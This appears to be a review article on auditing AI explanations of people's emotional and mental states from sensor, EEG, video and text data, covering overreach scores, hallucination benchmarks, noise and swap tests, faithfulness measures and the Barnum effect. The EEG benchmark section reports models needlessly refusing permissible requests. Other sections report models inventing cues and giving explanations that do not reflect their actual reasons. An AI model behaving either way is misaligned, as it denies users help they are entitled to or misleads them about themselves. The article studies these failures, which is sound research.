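| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

In StudentLife, the average overreach score fell from 2.7 out of 16 under the open prompt to 1.6 under the rules. GPT-5-nano accounted for about two-thirds of the average fall in StudentLife and three-quarters in the other datasets, because it overreached more than the other models under the open prompt and responded strongly to the rules. Qwen's score barely changed in CollegeExperience.

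Unsupported causes were the largest problem. Under the open prompt, the judge marked 39% of the possible items in that group in StudentLife, 30% in GLOBEM and 33% in CollegeExperience. Excessive confidence was next, at 23% to 26%. The rate for diagnostic claims was 17% to 22%, or more than one mark for every two explanations. Few marks concerned gaps in the data (2% to 4%), and almost none concerned timing. Typically, the model described the day correctly and then added claims about stress, fatigue or social withdrawal. The bounded prompt reduced causal and diagnostic claims more consistently than confidence.

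More evidence did not reliably help. Under the open prompt, the average score in StudentLife was 0.170 at the lowest level of evidence and 0.168 at the highest. The average fell from 0.164 to 0.125 in GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 in CollegeExperience, but largely because Llama's score fell. GPT-5-nano's score rose slightly in all three datasets. Zhu and colleagues suggest that rich records supply material for a story without showing what caused what. For example, a model given a Thursday deadline could easily write that a student slept badly from worry about coursework, even if the student had finished the work on Monday.

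In a few combinations, the rules made the scores worse. Llama's score in GLOBEM rose from 0.023 to 0.038 at the middle level and from 0.016 to 0.025 at the highest, and in CollegeExperience it rose from 0.016 to 0.026 at the highest level. The relative increases were large (51% to 67%) and all three were statistically significant, but they amount to only one extra mark for every four to seven explanations.

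### Why "may suggest stress" can still overreach

Hedging a claim makes it less certain but doesn't change its content. Zhu and colleagues point out that "may suggest stress" still overreaches if the record contains no evidence of stress. This is because the reader will take "suggest" to mean that the record makes stress more likely.

Whether it does depends on how often the same record would appear with and without stress:

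odds of stress after seeing the data = odds before × P(data | stress) / P(data | no stress)

Suppose a student is stressed on 30 days out of 100 and has low activity on one day in six, whether stressed or not. The ratio of the two rates is 1, so after a low-activity day the chance of stress is still 30%. Saying that low activity "may suggest stress" would then be misleading, however cautious it sounds. If the student instead had low activity on one in four stressed days and one in eight other days, the ratio would be 2 and the chance of stress would rise to 46%, which would give the phrase some support. The models had no such figures for any student and could not have estimated them from three days of readings.

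The evidence-bounded prompt gives "may suggest" as an example of good hedging. A model can hedge this way without tracing causes to the data, as another rule requires, and so produce a sentence that the judge is supposed to mark. This may partly explain why so much overreach remained despite the rules.

An audit could also reasonably be less strict than this one. "Poor sleep often follows stress, illness or late coffee, and your record can't show whether any of these applies" makes no claim about the student and could be useful. But Zhu and colleagues told the judge not to use outside knowledge to justify an explanation, so the judge might mark that sentence as well.

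### How far to trust the score

Equal weighting is a problem if the score is meant to reflect harm. The judge might mark three items for "This looks like the start of a depressive episode" (condition, escalation and overstated certainty), giving it a score of 0.19. It might mark four for "A busy week probably threw off her routine, so she walked less" (unsupported cause, speculative mechanism, unobserved context and overstated certainty), giving it 0.25. If both explanations were wrong, most people would rather receive the second. If the judge marked only the condition item for the first, it would score 0.06, below the average for explanations written under the bounded prompt.

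The score also counts kinds of fault, not the number of faulty claims. An explanation that names ten unsupported causes gets the same mark for that item as an explanation that names one. A single bad sentence can also trigger several items. The four items on timing errors mainly lower the average, because such errors hardly ever occurred. Dropping those items would raise every score by about a third.

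A model can score zero by only listing the readings. Llama's very low scores at the higher levels of evidence therefore don't show whether it was restrained or whether, as a small model, it recited a long record instead of explaining it.

The judging is also open to doubt. Two of the researchers independently checked 100 explanations and agreed in 75% of cases on whether there was any overreach. They agreed on 86.3% of individual items, but if they marked items about as often as the judge did (roughly 12% of the time), chance agreement would be 79% and kappa only about 0.35. Their scores for the same explanation differed by 0.091 on average, which is more than the bounded prompt's average effect in any dataset. Random disagreement of that size largely cancels out over thousands of explanations, but a consistent bias in the judge would not.

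Zhu and colleagues do not report how often the judge agreed with the two humans. Readers need this figure most, because the judge produced every score in the results. The judge's input also included the type of prompt, so it could have scored explanations more leniently when the prompt type indicated strict rules. Model judges have other weaknesses that affect many studies besides this one.

The results may not hold for stronger models. All three models that wrote explanations were small, and two date from 2024. A larger model would probably follow the rules better, as GPT-5-nano did, but it might also write a richer and more persuasive story when given no rules.

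None of this undermines the main finding, which does not depend on exact figures. Models asked to explain an ordinary dip in a sensor record regularly gave causes that the record did not contain. This finding does not show how many of those causes were true. The StudentLife app also collected students' reports of stress, so a later study could check at least some attributions to stress against what the student reported that day.

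### Cues that are not there

None of the 16 items deals directly with misreading the data, such as reporting four hours of sleep when the record shows eight. Nor does any item reward a model for noticing that a reading is impossible. One GLOBEM case lists 25.67 hours of sleep on a day flagged for poor sleep, and GPT-5-nano offered possible explanations for it.

With video or sound, misreading becomes a more serious problem, because the model has to extract the cues itself. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EmotionHallucer*, built a test for this from 2,742 yes-or-no questions. They arranged the questions in pairs. In one pair based on a group photograph, the altered statement claims that the person with the red tie has a happy expression, when everyone except that person is smiling. The model has to accept the correct statement and reject the altered one:

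score = pairs with both answers right / all pairs

Random guessing would give 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%.

Three categories of question test textbook knowledge of emotion, covering theories, definitions and research findings. The other four test perception, with questions about which emotion is present, how strong it is, which cues support it, and whether the conclusion fits the cues. The table gives scores for three of the 38 models that Xing and colleagues tested. The totals also include questions about written reviews.

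| Questions about | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | Emotion-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook knowledge | 75.5% | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| Images | 56.7% | 32.7% | 14.0% |
| Speech | 24.5% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Short videos | 30.8% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Long videos | 20.9% | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| All questions | 44.2% | 18.7% | 15.4% |

A score far below 25%, the level expected from guessing, mostly reflects a tendency to give the same answer to both statements in a pair. A model that always does this scores zero. On speech, Qwen2.5-Omni rejected 99.5% of the altered statements but also 98.6% of the correct ones. Xing and colleagues also track this tendency by comparing the number of "yes" answers with the correct number and by calculating the share of wrong answers that were "yes".

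Gemini-2.5-Pro could answer most questions about the psychology of emotion but did no better than chance on a recording of a voice. General knowledge about emotion is not enough to judge whether a particular speaker sounds anxious. Even a model trained specifically on emotion can fail this kind of test. According to Xing and colleagues, Emotion-LLaMA recognises emotions very well in the MER 2023 dataset, but it got only 10.7% of pairs right when they turned clips from the same source into questions about invented content. Learning to label emotions evidently doesn't ensure that a model can judge whether a description of a clip is true.

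Xing and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model first lists what it can see and hear, answers, explains its answer, and then answers again. This raised scores on the perception questions from 33.4% to 37.8% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 10.5% to 20.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni, and from 9.7% to 26.0% for Emotion-LLaMA. The final scores of the last two models were close to chance.

The models are from April 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. Testing newer models would not fix another limitation of the design, which is that a model that correctly rejects "her eyes fill with tears" when somebody proposes it might still write those words unprompted. The correct answers also come from human labels and, for speech, from the emotion an actor was performing, not from what anyone felt.

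### Counting unsupported claims in free text

*Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs* evaluates text that the model writes itself. One language model splits the answer into claims and assigns each to one of six facets. Three are perceptual (expression, action and audio), and three are psychological: instinct (an immediate emotional impression), logic (the steps of reasoning) and conclusion (the overall judgement). A judge model then compares each claim with the clip and marks it as supported or not.

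emotion hallucination rate = unsupported claims / all claims

The researchers calculate a rate for each facet, for the three perceptual facets together, for the three psychological ones together, and for all six. Suppose an answer about the grieving man whose eyes stay dry contains eight claims, and two of them (his tears and a shaking voice) have no support in the footage. The rate is 25%. If the model adds eight safe, supported claims about where he looks and how he sits, the rate falls to 12.5%, although both unsupported claims remain. Adding such claims doesn't lower the overreach score, because that score doesn't depend on the number of claims.

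On 532 clips, the overall rate for 19 models ranged from 14.9% for Qwen3-VL-30B to 42.2% for Otter, an older video model. The rate was 18.0% for Gemini-2.5-flash and 24.4% for GPT-4o, which received only ten frames per video. Models built for emotion did badly, with rates of 32.4% for AffectGPT, 35.6% for Emotion-LLaMA and 41.3% for R1-Omni. Describing visible cues accurately did not guarantee accurate psychological claims. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 5.7% of claims about visible cues were unsupported, compared with 18.9% of psychological claims.

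Emotion-LLaMA had the highest error rate for body movements, at 77.9%, and the lowest for logic, at 12.4%. The judge assesses logic partly against the model's earlier reasoning, so it can rate an inference about emotion as logical even if the model invented the gestures behind it.

In this study, three experts rated 100 answers, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 and a kappa of 0.77 with the automatic scores. The study doesn't report how well the experts agreed with one another. The judge models were Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3, and the five lowest error rates all belong to Qwen models, including Qwen2.5-Omni. Those models may be better, but they may also make the same mistakes as the judges, in which case the judges would miss them.

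### Correcting a model while it writes

The same researchers used their evaluator to correct answers as the model wrote them. Their method, HMER, works one sentence at a time. After the model drafts a sentence, the evaluator marks any unsupported claims, and the system records the words involved. The model then redrafts the sentence up to three times, with those words made less likely. The system keeps the version with the lowest error rate, and the model continues from it, so that a rejected claim can't influence later sentences.

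The adjustment applies to the raw scores that a model gives to every word in its vocabulary before converting them into probabilities:

new score = old score − 50 × p × h

Here p is the probability that the model currently gives the word, and h measures how strongly the model favoured that word at the points where it wrote unsupported claims. The penalty covers alternatives as well as the word written, because a model that could no longer write "aggressive" might otherwise switch to "hostile" and make the same unsupported claim.

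HMER reduced the overall rate from 32.4% to 23.5% for AffectGPT, from 41.3% to 31.5% for R1-Omni, and from 16.1% to 12.8% for Qwen2.5-Omni. For AffectGPT, the F1 score for emotion labels rose only from 52.2 to 55.2. General methods against hallucination sometimes reduced one type of error but increased another. VCD, for example, lowered R1-Omni's rate of errors about sound from 67.6% to 59.0% but raised its rate of errors about movement from 59.2% to 68.4%.

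These gains probably overstate the real improvement, because the evaluator that guided the rewriting also produced the final scores. Any error it missed would remain after the rewriting and count as correct. By HMER's own measure, the self-checking method from EmotionHallucer did better than HMER on Qwen2.5-Omni, bringing it down to 12.1%, although it made R1-Omni worse.

In one example, AffectGPT first described a trembling voice and a calm, focused manner, and inferred pride or confidence. After correction, it described a neutral face and a composed voice, and concluded that it could not determine the specific emotional state. The researchers present this as a drawback of their method, which they say made the model too cautious. But the cautious answer is better if the clip was ambiguous.

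### Refusing too much and too little

In *What the LLM Should Not Say*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether caution was appropriate given what the data could support. They work for NeuraDock, which makes a headset with seven EEG electrodes, all towards the back of the head, and software that uses a language model to explain the results. The software calculates the measurements, and the language model receives a short summary, not the raw recording.

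The team wrote 36 questions that a user might ask. For each, the model had to classify the request as supported, supported with a caveat, unsupported, or not implemented in the software. One question was whether the device could recognise emotion from frontal alpha asymmetry, a difference in brain rhythms between the left and right sides of the forehead. The right answer is "unsupported", because the headset has no electrodes there. Another was whether an asymmetry at the back of the head identifies a positive emotion, and the right answer is again "unsupported". Other questions were whether a clean recording proves that the wearer was attentive and whether the output could diagnose visual fatigue.

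Two models, qwen3.7-max and kimi-k2.6, answered every question at four levels of background information, for a total of 288 answers. They made the right decision 58.3% of the time with only a general instruction about EEG. That rose to 70.8% with a description of the hardware, 76.4% with added software details, and 79.2% with the full set, which included scientific limits and worked examples.

Xu and colleagues also used a stricter standard, the "safe response", which required the right decision, at least two-thirds of the required facts, and none of a list of false claims. The share of safe responses rose from 26.4% with the general instruction to 66.7% with the full set of information, slightly below the 68.1% that the models achieved without the scientific limits and examples. Responses that failed this standard were not necessarily dangerous. Of the 24 failures with full information,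 nine had the right decision but left out facts. Most of the others involved conditional requests, where the model dropped a necessary caveat or refused something it could partly have done.

The models with the general instruction never accepted an unsupported request, which is the error people usually worry about in such systems, but they refused 27.8% of the requests that were possible. Full information reduced these needless refusals to 8.3% but led to one wrongly accepted request in 72 answers.

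The company was testing its own product, so it had an interest in the result. The team also wrote the correct answers from the same documentation it gave the models, and a planned check by three independent reviewers was unfinished at publication. Some of the needless refusals reflect missing information, because a model without the manual can't determine whether the software lets users exclude certain trials. Only two of the 36 questions concern emotion. The study is better evidence that a model needs information about the limits of its instrument than of how well any model describes feelings.

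### What each audit counts as an error

| Measure | An error is | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach score | A kind of inference that goes beyond the record, counted once per explanation | Misread values, repeated faults and unhelpful answers |
| EmotionHallucer | A wrong answer to either statement in a pair | Anything the model would invent in its own words |
| Emotion hallucination rate | Each written claim that the judge finds unsupported by the clip | Important cues that the model leaves out |
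| EEG boundary benchmark | A wrong decision about what the device, software or result can support, including a needless refusal | Whether a full written account of a person would be sound |

The measures differ most clearly in how they treat an answer such as "the data cannot show what this person feels". The overreach score does not penalise it, so a developer who optimised only that score could end up with a system that never explains anything. The emotion hallucination rate would usually not penalise it either, because it makes no claim about a cue, although a judge could mark it as wrong if the clip clearly supports an emotion. EmotionHallucer requires a yes or no answer, so a model cannot give this one. Under the EEG benchmark's rules, it would be right for some requests and an error for others.

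Similar scores on the two measures also mean different things. An overreach score of 0.15 means explanations contain, on average, between two and three of the 16 kinds of fault, while an emotion hallucination rate of 15% means roughly one claim in seven lacks support. A system could do well on one measure and badly on the other, for example by describing every reading correctly and then adding one confident paragraph about burnout.

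A claim can also match the data without being based on it. If most people in a set of clips are smiling, a model that mentions a smile every time will usually be right and will score well on all of these measures. To find out whether the model used the clip, researchers have to remove or alter the signal and see whether the explanation changes.

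## Tests of whether an explanation depends on the signal and on the model's reasons

To test whether an explanation depends on the input, researchers change one thing in the input, keep everything else the same and run the model again. A system that writes "his eyes fill with tears" should not write it when the screen is black or when the man is laughing.

| Test | What the researcher does | A pass shows that | A failure shows that |
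|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | Removes the recording and leaves the question | The answer needed the recording | The question and general knowledge were enough |
| Noise | Replaces the recording with random numbers | The recording contributed something | The system would have scored as well without it |
| Another person's signal | Substitutes a real recording of someone in a different state | The account follows the recording | The account would fit almost anyone |
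| Deletion of cited evidence | Removes the words or cues the explanation names | The cited evidence affected the answer | Something else was enough to produce it |
| Repeated runs | Submits the same input again | The account is stable | The account varies for reasons unrelated to the person |

The swap test is harder to pass than the noise test because random numbers look unlike any real recording, and a system might react to them without being able to tell one person's state from another's. Passing does not mean an explanation is accurate, since a system that responds only to eye blinks in an EEG recording could pass several of these tests.

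### Repeated runs

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two accounts of the same recording can differ. A researcher needs to know how much they differ to interpret the other tests. If 30% of a system's claims change when it describes the same recording twice, and 35% change when it receives another person's recording, the swap accounts for only about five percentage points.

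Garbey, Lesport and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility study on a noninvasive assessment of ALS patient emotional state*, measured how repeatable language models' anxiety ratings were. The patients had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually destroys the nerve cells that control movement. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude used transcripts of clinic visits to rate each patient's anxiety about breathing, mobility, nutrition and money from 0 (none) to 3 (extreme). A few days later, the researchers submitted the same transcripts and prompt again in new conversations.

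They report that the largest change on any question was "larger than 2" in 40% of cases for ChatGPT, 80% for Gemini and 20% for Claude. Taken literally, this means that ratings jumped from one end of the scale to the other. The researchers may have meant changes of two points or more, which would still be large. They also combined the four ratings into a single distance:

distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄²)

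where each d is the difference on one question. The models' ratings were about 2 away from those of the neurologist who had examined the patient, which is equivalent to being one point off on every question. The distance between two runs of the same model was about as large.

The comparison used the study's first group of 14 patients, and the companies may have updated their models between runs, although the researchers tried to avoid this. The study tested ratings, not prose. But if a model rates a patient's anxiety about breathing as absent in one run and extreme in the next, explanations of the two ratings can't both be right. Stable ratings could also be inaccurate, since a model that calls every patient "moderately anxious" is perfectly repeatable.

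### Feeding noise to systems that turn EEG into text

Some systems try to reconstruct the sentence a person is reading from their EEG. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, trained such systems on either real EEG or random numbers, then tested them on one or the other. The table gives BLEU-1 scores for a system built on the language model BART. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of generated words that also appear in the correct sentence.

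| Trained on | Tested on | Model writes unaided | Model receives the correct previous words |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 39.31 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 39.34 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 39.67 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 39.69 |

The brain recordings made no useful difference. The last column shows scores with teacher forcing, in which the software supplies the correct previous words at every step, whatever the model wrote. Teacher forcing roughly triples the score, and earlier work had reported results obtained this way, but it would not be possible in real use because nobody would have the correct sentence to supply.

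Working unaided from the EEG of a participant who was reading a lukewarm film review, the system wrote that a man had been elected to the US House of Representatives in 1946. The sentence was fluent and specific but unrelated to the review.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise test with eight models on the same reading data and again found no reliable difference between EEG and noise. They attribute this to the data, because EEG changes from day to day and the participants had not read the same sentences repeatedly. In their own dataset, people silently recalled each sentence 4 or 16 times over several days. The models' internal representations of the EEG then correlated with those of the sentences at 0.09 to 0.17, compared with 0.01 to 0.07 for noise. However, the noise scores for all eight models are identical in the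 old and new datasets, which suggests that the team reused the old scores instead of measuring new ones.

Fluency can stay high even when a system gets less from the signal. *From Neural Tokens to Language* (2026) describes a system that captions pictures using the EEG of people looking at them. GPT-4o rated the captions from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the reference caption's content they preserved. With the researchers' own EEG encoder, the captions scored 4.78 for fluency and 1.93 for adequacy. With EEGNet, an encoder that was much worse at identifying what kind of object people had seen, adequacy was 1.36, but fluency was 4.79. The captions' content does depend on the EEG, since masking all but the last fifth of each recording lowered a score for word overlap with the reference captions from 36.2 to 26.5.

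*A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) recommends comparing every such system's results on EEG with its results on noise of the same dimensions, without teacher forcing. The ablations in *E²-LLM* (tests that remove one part of a system at a time) take out training stages or the answer format but keep the EEG. E²-LLM's labels are far more accurate than chance, so they must depend on the input. The accompanying prose may depend only on the label, since "loss or disappointment" could follow from the word "sadness" alone. Researchers could test this by swapping recordings from two people with the same label. If the swap changes the descriptions no more than rerunning the model on the same recording does, the prose adds nothing about the individual.

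### EEGProbe

A model can also answer a question about a recording by relying on the question's wording. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EEGProbe*, tried to remove questions that could be answered this way from a test of general-purpose models. They gave each candidate question, without its EEG, to ChatGPT, Qwen, Claude and Grok, and discarded it if any of the four answered correctly. Two of the researchers then checked that the EEG supported the answer to each remaining question. The final test has 620 questions from 15 datasets, divided into 13 tasks.

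This filter also discards many questions that do require the signal, because if four models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). The remaining questions are those that all four models got wrong, so a model that ignores the EEG and guesses in the same way could score below chance (25%).

The table shows results for four of the 11 models tested, on four of the tasks and overall.

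| Model | Emotion | Seizure detection | Matching EEG to an image | Describing frequency bands | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.0 | 64.0 | 24.0 | 80.8 | 41.6 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 26.0 | 58.0 | 36.0 | 46.7 | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 50.0 | 24.0 | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40.0 | 54.0 | 24.0 | 45.4 | 34.2 |
| Average of 11 models | 26.0 | 52.9 | 26.9 | 48.1 | 33.9 |
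| Guessing | 25 | 50 | 25 | – | – |

The models did no better than guessing on emotion. GPT-4.1 mini got 20 of 50 correct (40%). If 11 models all guessed, the best of them would do at least that well about one time in seven.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.8% for its written descriptions of frequency bands, which language models marked against experts' reference answers, but it identified emotions at close to chance. It could therefore describe the brain signal correctly and then draw a conclusion about emotion that the signal doesn't support. A specialist who checked only the description would be wrongly reassured about the conclusion.

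The researchers also read GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to 30 questions about which picture a person had been looking at. It got 22 wrong. In 11 of those, it cited features of the EEG that did not favour the chosen picture over the others, and in six it read specific content into ordinary variation in the signal. In another task, it had to identify the source of interference in a recording or say that there was none, and it failed to recognise any of the nine clean recordings.

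These scores probably understate what the models can do, because the models received the EEG as long lists of numbers, had no special training, and ran with any optional reasoning mode switched off. In picture matching, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on new questions rose from 4 to 8 out of 20 when it was advised to cite only evidence that separates the options. Five answers improved and one got worse, so the gain could easily be luck.

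The filter shows that a question requires the signal, but not that a model used the signal to answer it correctly. The reasons the model gives need a separate test.

### Did the cited words produce the answer?

Mehrazar, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Explain Themselves in Low-Resource Languages?*, tested such reasons on 300 Persian texts, each labelled with one of six emotions. Four models named the emotion in each text and listed the five words that had influenced them most. The researchers then asked for the emotion again, first with those words replaced by a placeholder and then with only those words left. They calculated two differences:

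comprehensiveness = confidence with the full text − confidence without the cited words

sufficiency = confidence with the full text − confidence with only the cited words

Confidence is the probability the model gives to its chosen label, after a correction for overconfidence. If the cited words drove the answer, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency close to zero. The researchers also counted how often the label changed. These are the results when the models named the emotion first and the words second:

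| Model | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Label changed without the words | Label changed with only the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 8.1 | 38% | 22% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.8 | −1.6 | 53% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 7.8 | 30% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.8 | 12.7 | 40% | 29% |

GPT-4o still gave the same emotion 62% of the time after all five words it had named as most influential were deleted from the text. In those cases, something it had not listed was enough to produce the answer. The listed words may still have contributed, because a text can express one emotion in several ways. A changed answer does not prove that the listed words were the most influential either, because deleting any five words from a short text could change its label, and the measures include no comparison with five words chosen at random.

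The numerical scores are also fragile. Before the correction for overconfidence, GPT-4-turbo's comprehensiveness was 47.1 instead of 17.8, although the explanations were the same.

Mehrazar and colleagues conclude that explanations are generally more faithful when the model answers before explaining. But a list of words that a model writes after choosing a label can't have caused the choice, so the deletion test shows only that the label is sensitive to those words.

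The researchers also compared the words the models chose with the words native Persian speakers chose. Pairs of models shared more than half of their words, while models and people agreed less. This comparison measures plausibility. If people think "alone" makes a sentence sad but the model relied on "rain", a faithful explanation has to cite "rain" and will score badly for agreement with people.

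Some studies use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with people. For *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (Bolegave and Bhattacharya, 2025), mental health professionals read 1,017 social media posts, highlighted the phrases that expressed depression and marked which of 12 symptoms were present. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro then explained the posts. The study's "faithfulness" score, the share of highlighted phrases that appear in the explanation, ranged from 0.45 to 0.62. The F1 score for symptoms ranged from 0.55 to 0.63. A language model rated the same explanations at least 4.9 out of 5 for coherence.

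These figures are useful because an explanation that omits half of what professionals consider important may mislead a reader. But they don't show what produced the model's answer. A model could reach its conclusion from the post's general tone and then quote every highlighted phrase. To test faithfulness, the researchers would have to delete a quoted phrase such as "i'm garbage" and check whether the model still reported feelings of worthlessness.

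### Reasons that leave out what mattered

The same problem affects models that write out their reasoning about video. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*, masked the picture or the sound in emotional clips and asked models about what they had removed. With the picture masked, AffectGPT-R1, a model trained to reason about emotion, answered yes to "Does the video show a frown?" and cited the speaker's angry tone.

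Random answers to yes-or-no questions would be right about half the time. The four existing models the team tested were right 35% to 57% of the time with the picture masked and 26% to 38% with the sound masked. An earlier study, *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025), found similar behaviour outside emotion research. When the picture was blacked out, most of the tested models still answered visual questions from the sound instead of declining.

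If the sound of a voice can lead a model to report a frown, an explanation such as "he is angry because he is frowning" may omit the evidence that produced the answer and cite a face the model never used.

Han and colleagues also counted how many of the cues that human annotators noted appeared in the models' reasoning. For most models, about half did. This is another measure of agreement with people, and a model may have used a cue, such as a furrowed brow, without mentioning it.

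Their remedy trains the model to make descriptions of a channel depend on that channel. For each word of such a description, the training software calculates

D = Σ p(w) × log[p(w) / p′(w)]

where p(w) is the probability of word w with the full clip, p′(w) is its probability with that channel partly masked, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If masking the picture makes no difference to the word "frown", D is zero. Training pushes D up for words that describe visible or audible cues, and also rewards the model for mentioning more of the annotated cues. Accuracy rose from 59.2% to 76.4% with the picture masked and from 33.0% to 50.6% with the sound masked, so on sound the improved model only matched a coin toss. The training also rewards much the same sensitivity that the test measures. A model might learn to withdraw its claims when the screen is blank without looking more carefully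 at a real face, and replacing one face with another would be a better check.

### Attention maps, decision trees and attribution maps

Some researchers try to extract a model's reasons from its internal calculations instead of asking the model for them. They often use attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of another part. *Collaborative Explainable AI for EEG Mental Health Monitoring* (2026) uses these weights to explain a language model that sorts people into four states, from relaxed to stressed. The data came from 24 people who looked at emotional pictures while wearing a headset with five electrodes. Software turned their EEG into written measurements, and the language model learned to answer with a state, an explanation and a confidence score.

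The researchers drew heatmaps of the measurements that appeared most important at each layer of the model. Alpha waves stood out for relaxed people and beta waves for stressed people, as textbooks would predict. They then trained a decision tree, a series of simple yes-or-no rules, to imitate the language model. The first rule tests how evenly the model spreads its attention in layer 34. A psychologist could not compare that with a patient, so the researchers linked it to alpha waves because both accompany the relaxed state. The paper doesn't report how often the tree reproduces the language model's answers, so the rules may describe a different decision process from the model's.

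The researchers also didn't remove the alpha measurements to see whether "relaxed" disappeared from the model's output. They acknowledge that their method uses statistical relationships and doesn't model causes, and that they judged the explanations mainly by consistency and physiological plausibility, without clinical experts. The training answers already linked the states to EEG measurements, so some of the explanations' agreement with textbooks may just reflect what the model learned to write.

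In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) applied six attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output, to five EEG classifiers. To check the results, they intervened on the input by masking one electrode channel at a time, and recorded how much the classifier's output for the correct category fell. They then compared the channel rankings from attribution and masking using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

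Integrated gradients, an attribution method, scored 0.98 for the healthy group and 0.97 for the depressed group on CBraMod, a classifier that separates people with depression from healthy people. Another method, GradCAM, scored −0.34 for the same classifier and healthy group. On normal recordings from a different dataset, integrated gradients scored −0.35 for the classifier BIOT. The same attribution method can therefore be a good guide to one classifier but mislead about another. Ma and Wang analysed only cases that the classifier got right with a probability of at least 0.7, so the results don't show whether the attribution maps explain its mistakes.

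In the last step, a language model uses the map to write a report for clinicians. The masking test doesn't cover this step. Even if the map is faithful to the classifier, the language model may add causes or clinical meanings that the map doesn't contain, as the models in the overreach audit did with sensor records.

### Does agreement with textbook neuroscience show faithfulness?

Agreement with textbook knowledge can provide some evidence when it comes from the attribution map. The map's calculation doesn't use that knowledge, so if the map highlights the back of the head in healthy people, where resting alpha waves are strongest, the match is unlikely to be an accident. Together with a ρ of 0.98, this is fairly good evidence that CBraMod uses the channels at the back of the head.

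Agreement in the written report is much weaker evidence, because the language model could probably write a sensible paragraph about almost any map. It has already learned textbook neuroscience, and Ma and Wang instruct it to relate the map to the known functions of brain regions.

People can do the same. Many researchers have linked depression to frontal alpha asymmetry. Ma and Wang did not find this asymmetry in their maps for depressed patients, and suggest that the classifier probably uses the information implicitly. That may be true, but comparing the maps with earlier findings tests the explanation only if a mismatch would count against it.

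A faithful explanation of a bad classifier should also contradict textbook accounts. Ma and Wang note that the high-frequency activity highlighted in healthy people probably includes signals from muscles. If a classifier relies on jaw tension, a faithful report has to mention it, even if that looks odd to a neurologist. Researchers could check the reports by giving the language model a map with the electrode names shuffled. If the model still describes a typical pattern of depression, its report does not depend on the map.

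## Studies of people who are told what they themselves feel

An explanation that stays the same no matter whose recording is used must either be vague enough to fit almost anyone or be wrong about most people. More than seventy years of experiments suggest that people often judge such descriptions of themselves badly, even though only they can compare the description with the feeling itself. This seems to be mainly because a sentence can be true of someone without saying anything specific to them.

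The experiments measure different outcomes. *Felt accuracy* is how accurate a description seems to the person it describes. A *changed self-judgement* is a change in how the person describes their own state after reading it. *Harm* means the person ends up worse off. A woman who reads that she is burnt out may agree without changing her view of herself, because she already thought so. Or she may reject the description and still worry about it all night.

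### Forer's thirteen statements

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes the classic demonstration, which took place in an introductory psychology class. Forer's students asked to take a personality test he had devised, a questionnaire about interests and ambitions, and 39 of them completed it. A week later, he gave each a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. All 39 sketches were identical, but nobody noticed because the students were sitting two seats apart for a quiz that day. Forer had taken most of the sketch's 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book. One was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself," and another described the reader as sociable at some times and reserved at others.

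The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the test revealed personality and how well the sketch captured their own. They then marked each statement true, false or uncertain. Sixteen gave the sketch a 5, eighteen a 4 and five a lower rating, for an average of 4.3. Only one student rated the test below 4. On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements. All but one accepted the statement about self-criticism, while only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

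Sixteen students called the sketch perfect, but only two students had marked every statement as true, so at least 14 called it perfect without accepting everything in it. Forer also found no significant relationship between how many statements students accepted and how highly they rated the test. He concluded that overall ratings mislead more than judgements of individual statements.

The Barnum effect is people's tendency to accept vague, general descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves. It is named after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who tried to offer something for everyone. Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed the research that followed Forer in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*. They argued that people who accept such statements are not simply gullible, because many of the statements do fit and readers usually have nothing to compare them with. On this view, Forer's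 students did criticise themselves, but they mistakenly believed that the test had detected this.

The same applies to a sentence such as "You have been holding things together for other people while feeling worn out yourself." It may be true of the man who reads it, but his agreement is almost no evidence that a language model can read his mood, because most people would agree with it too.

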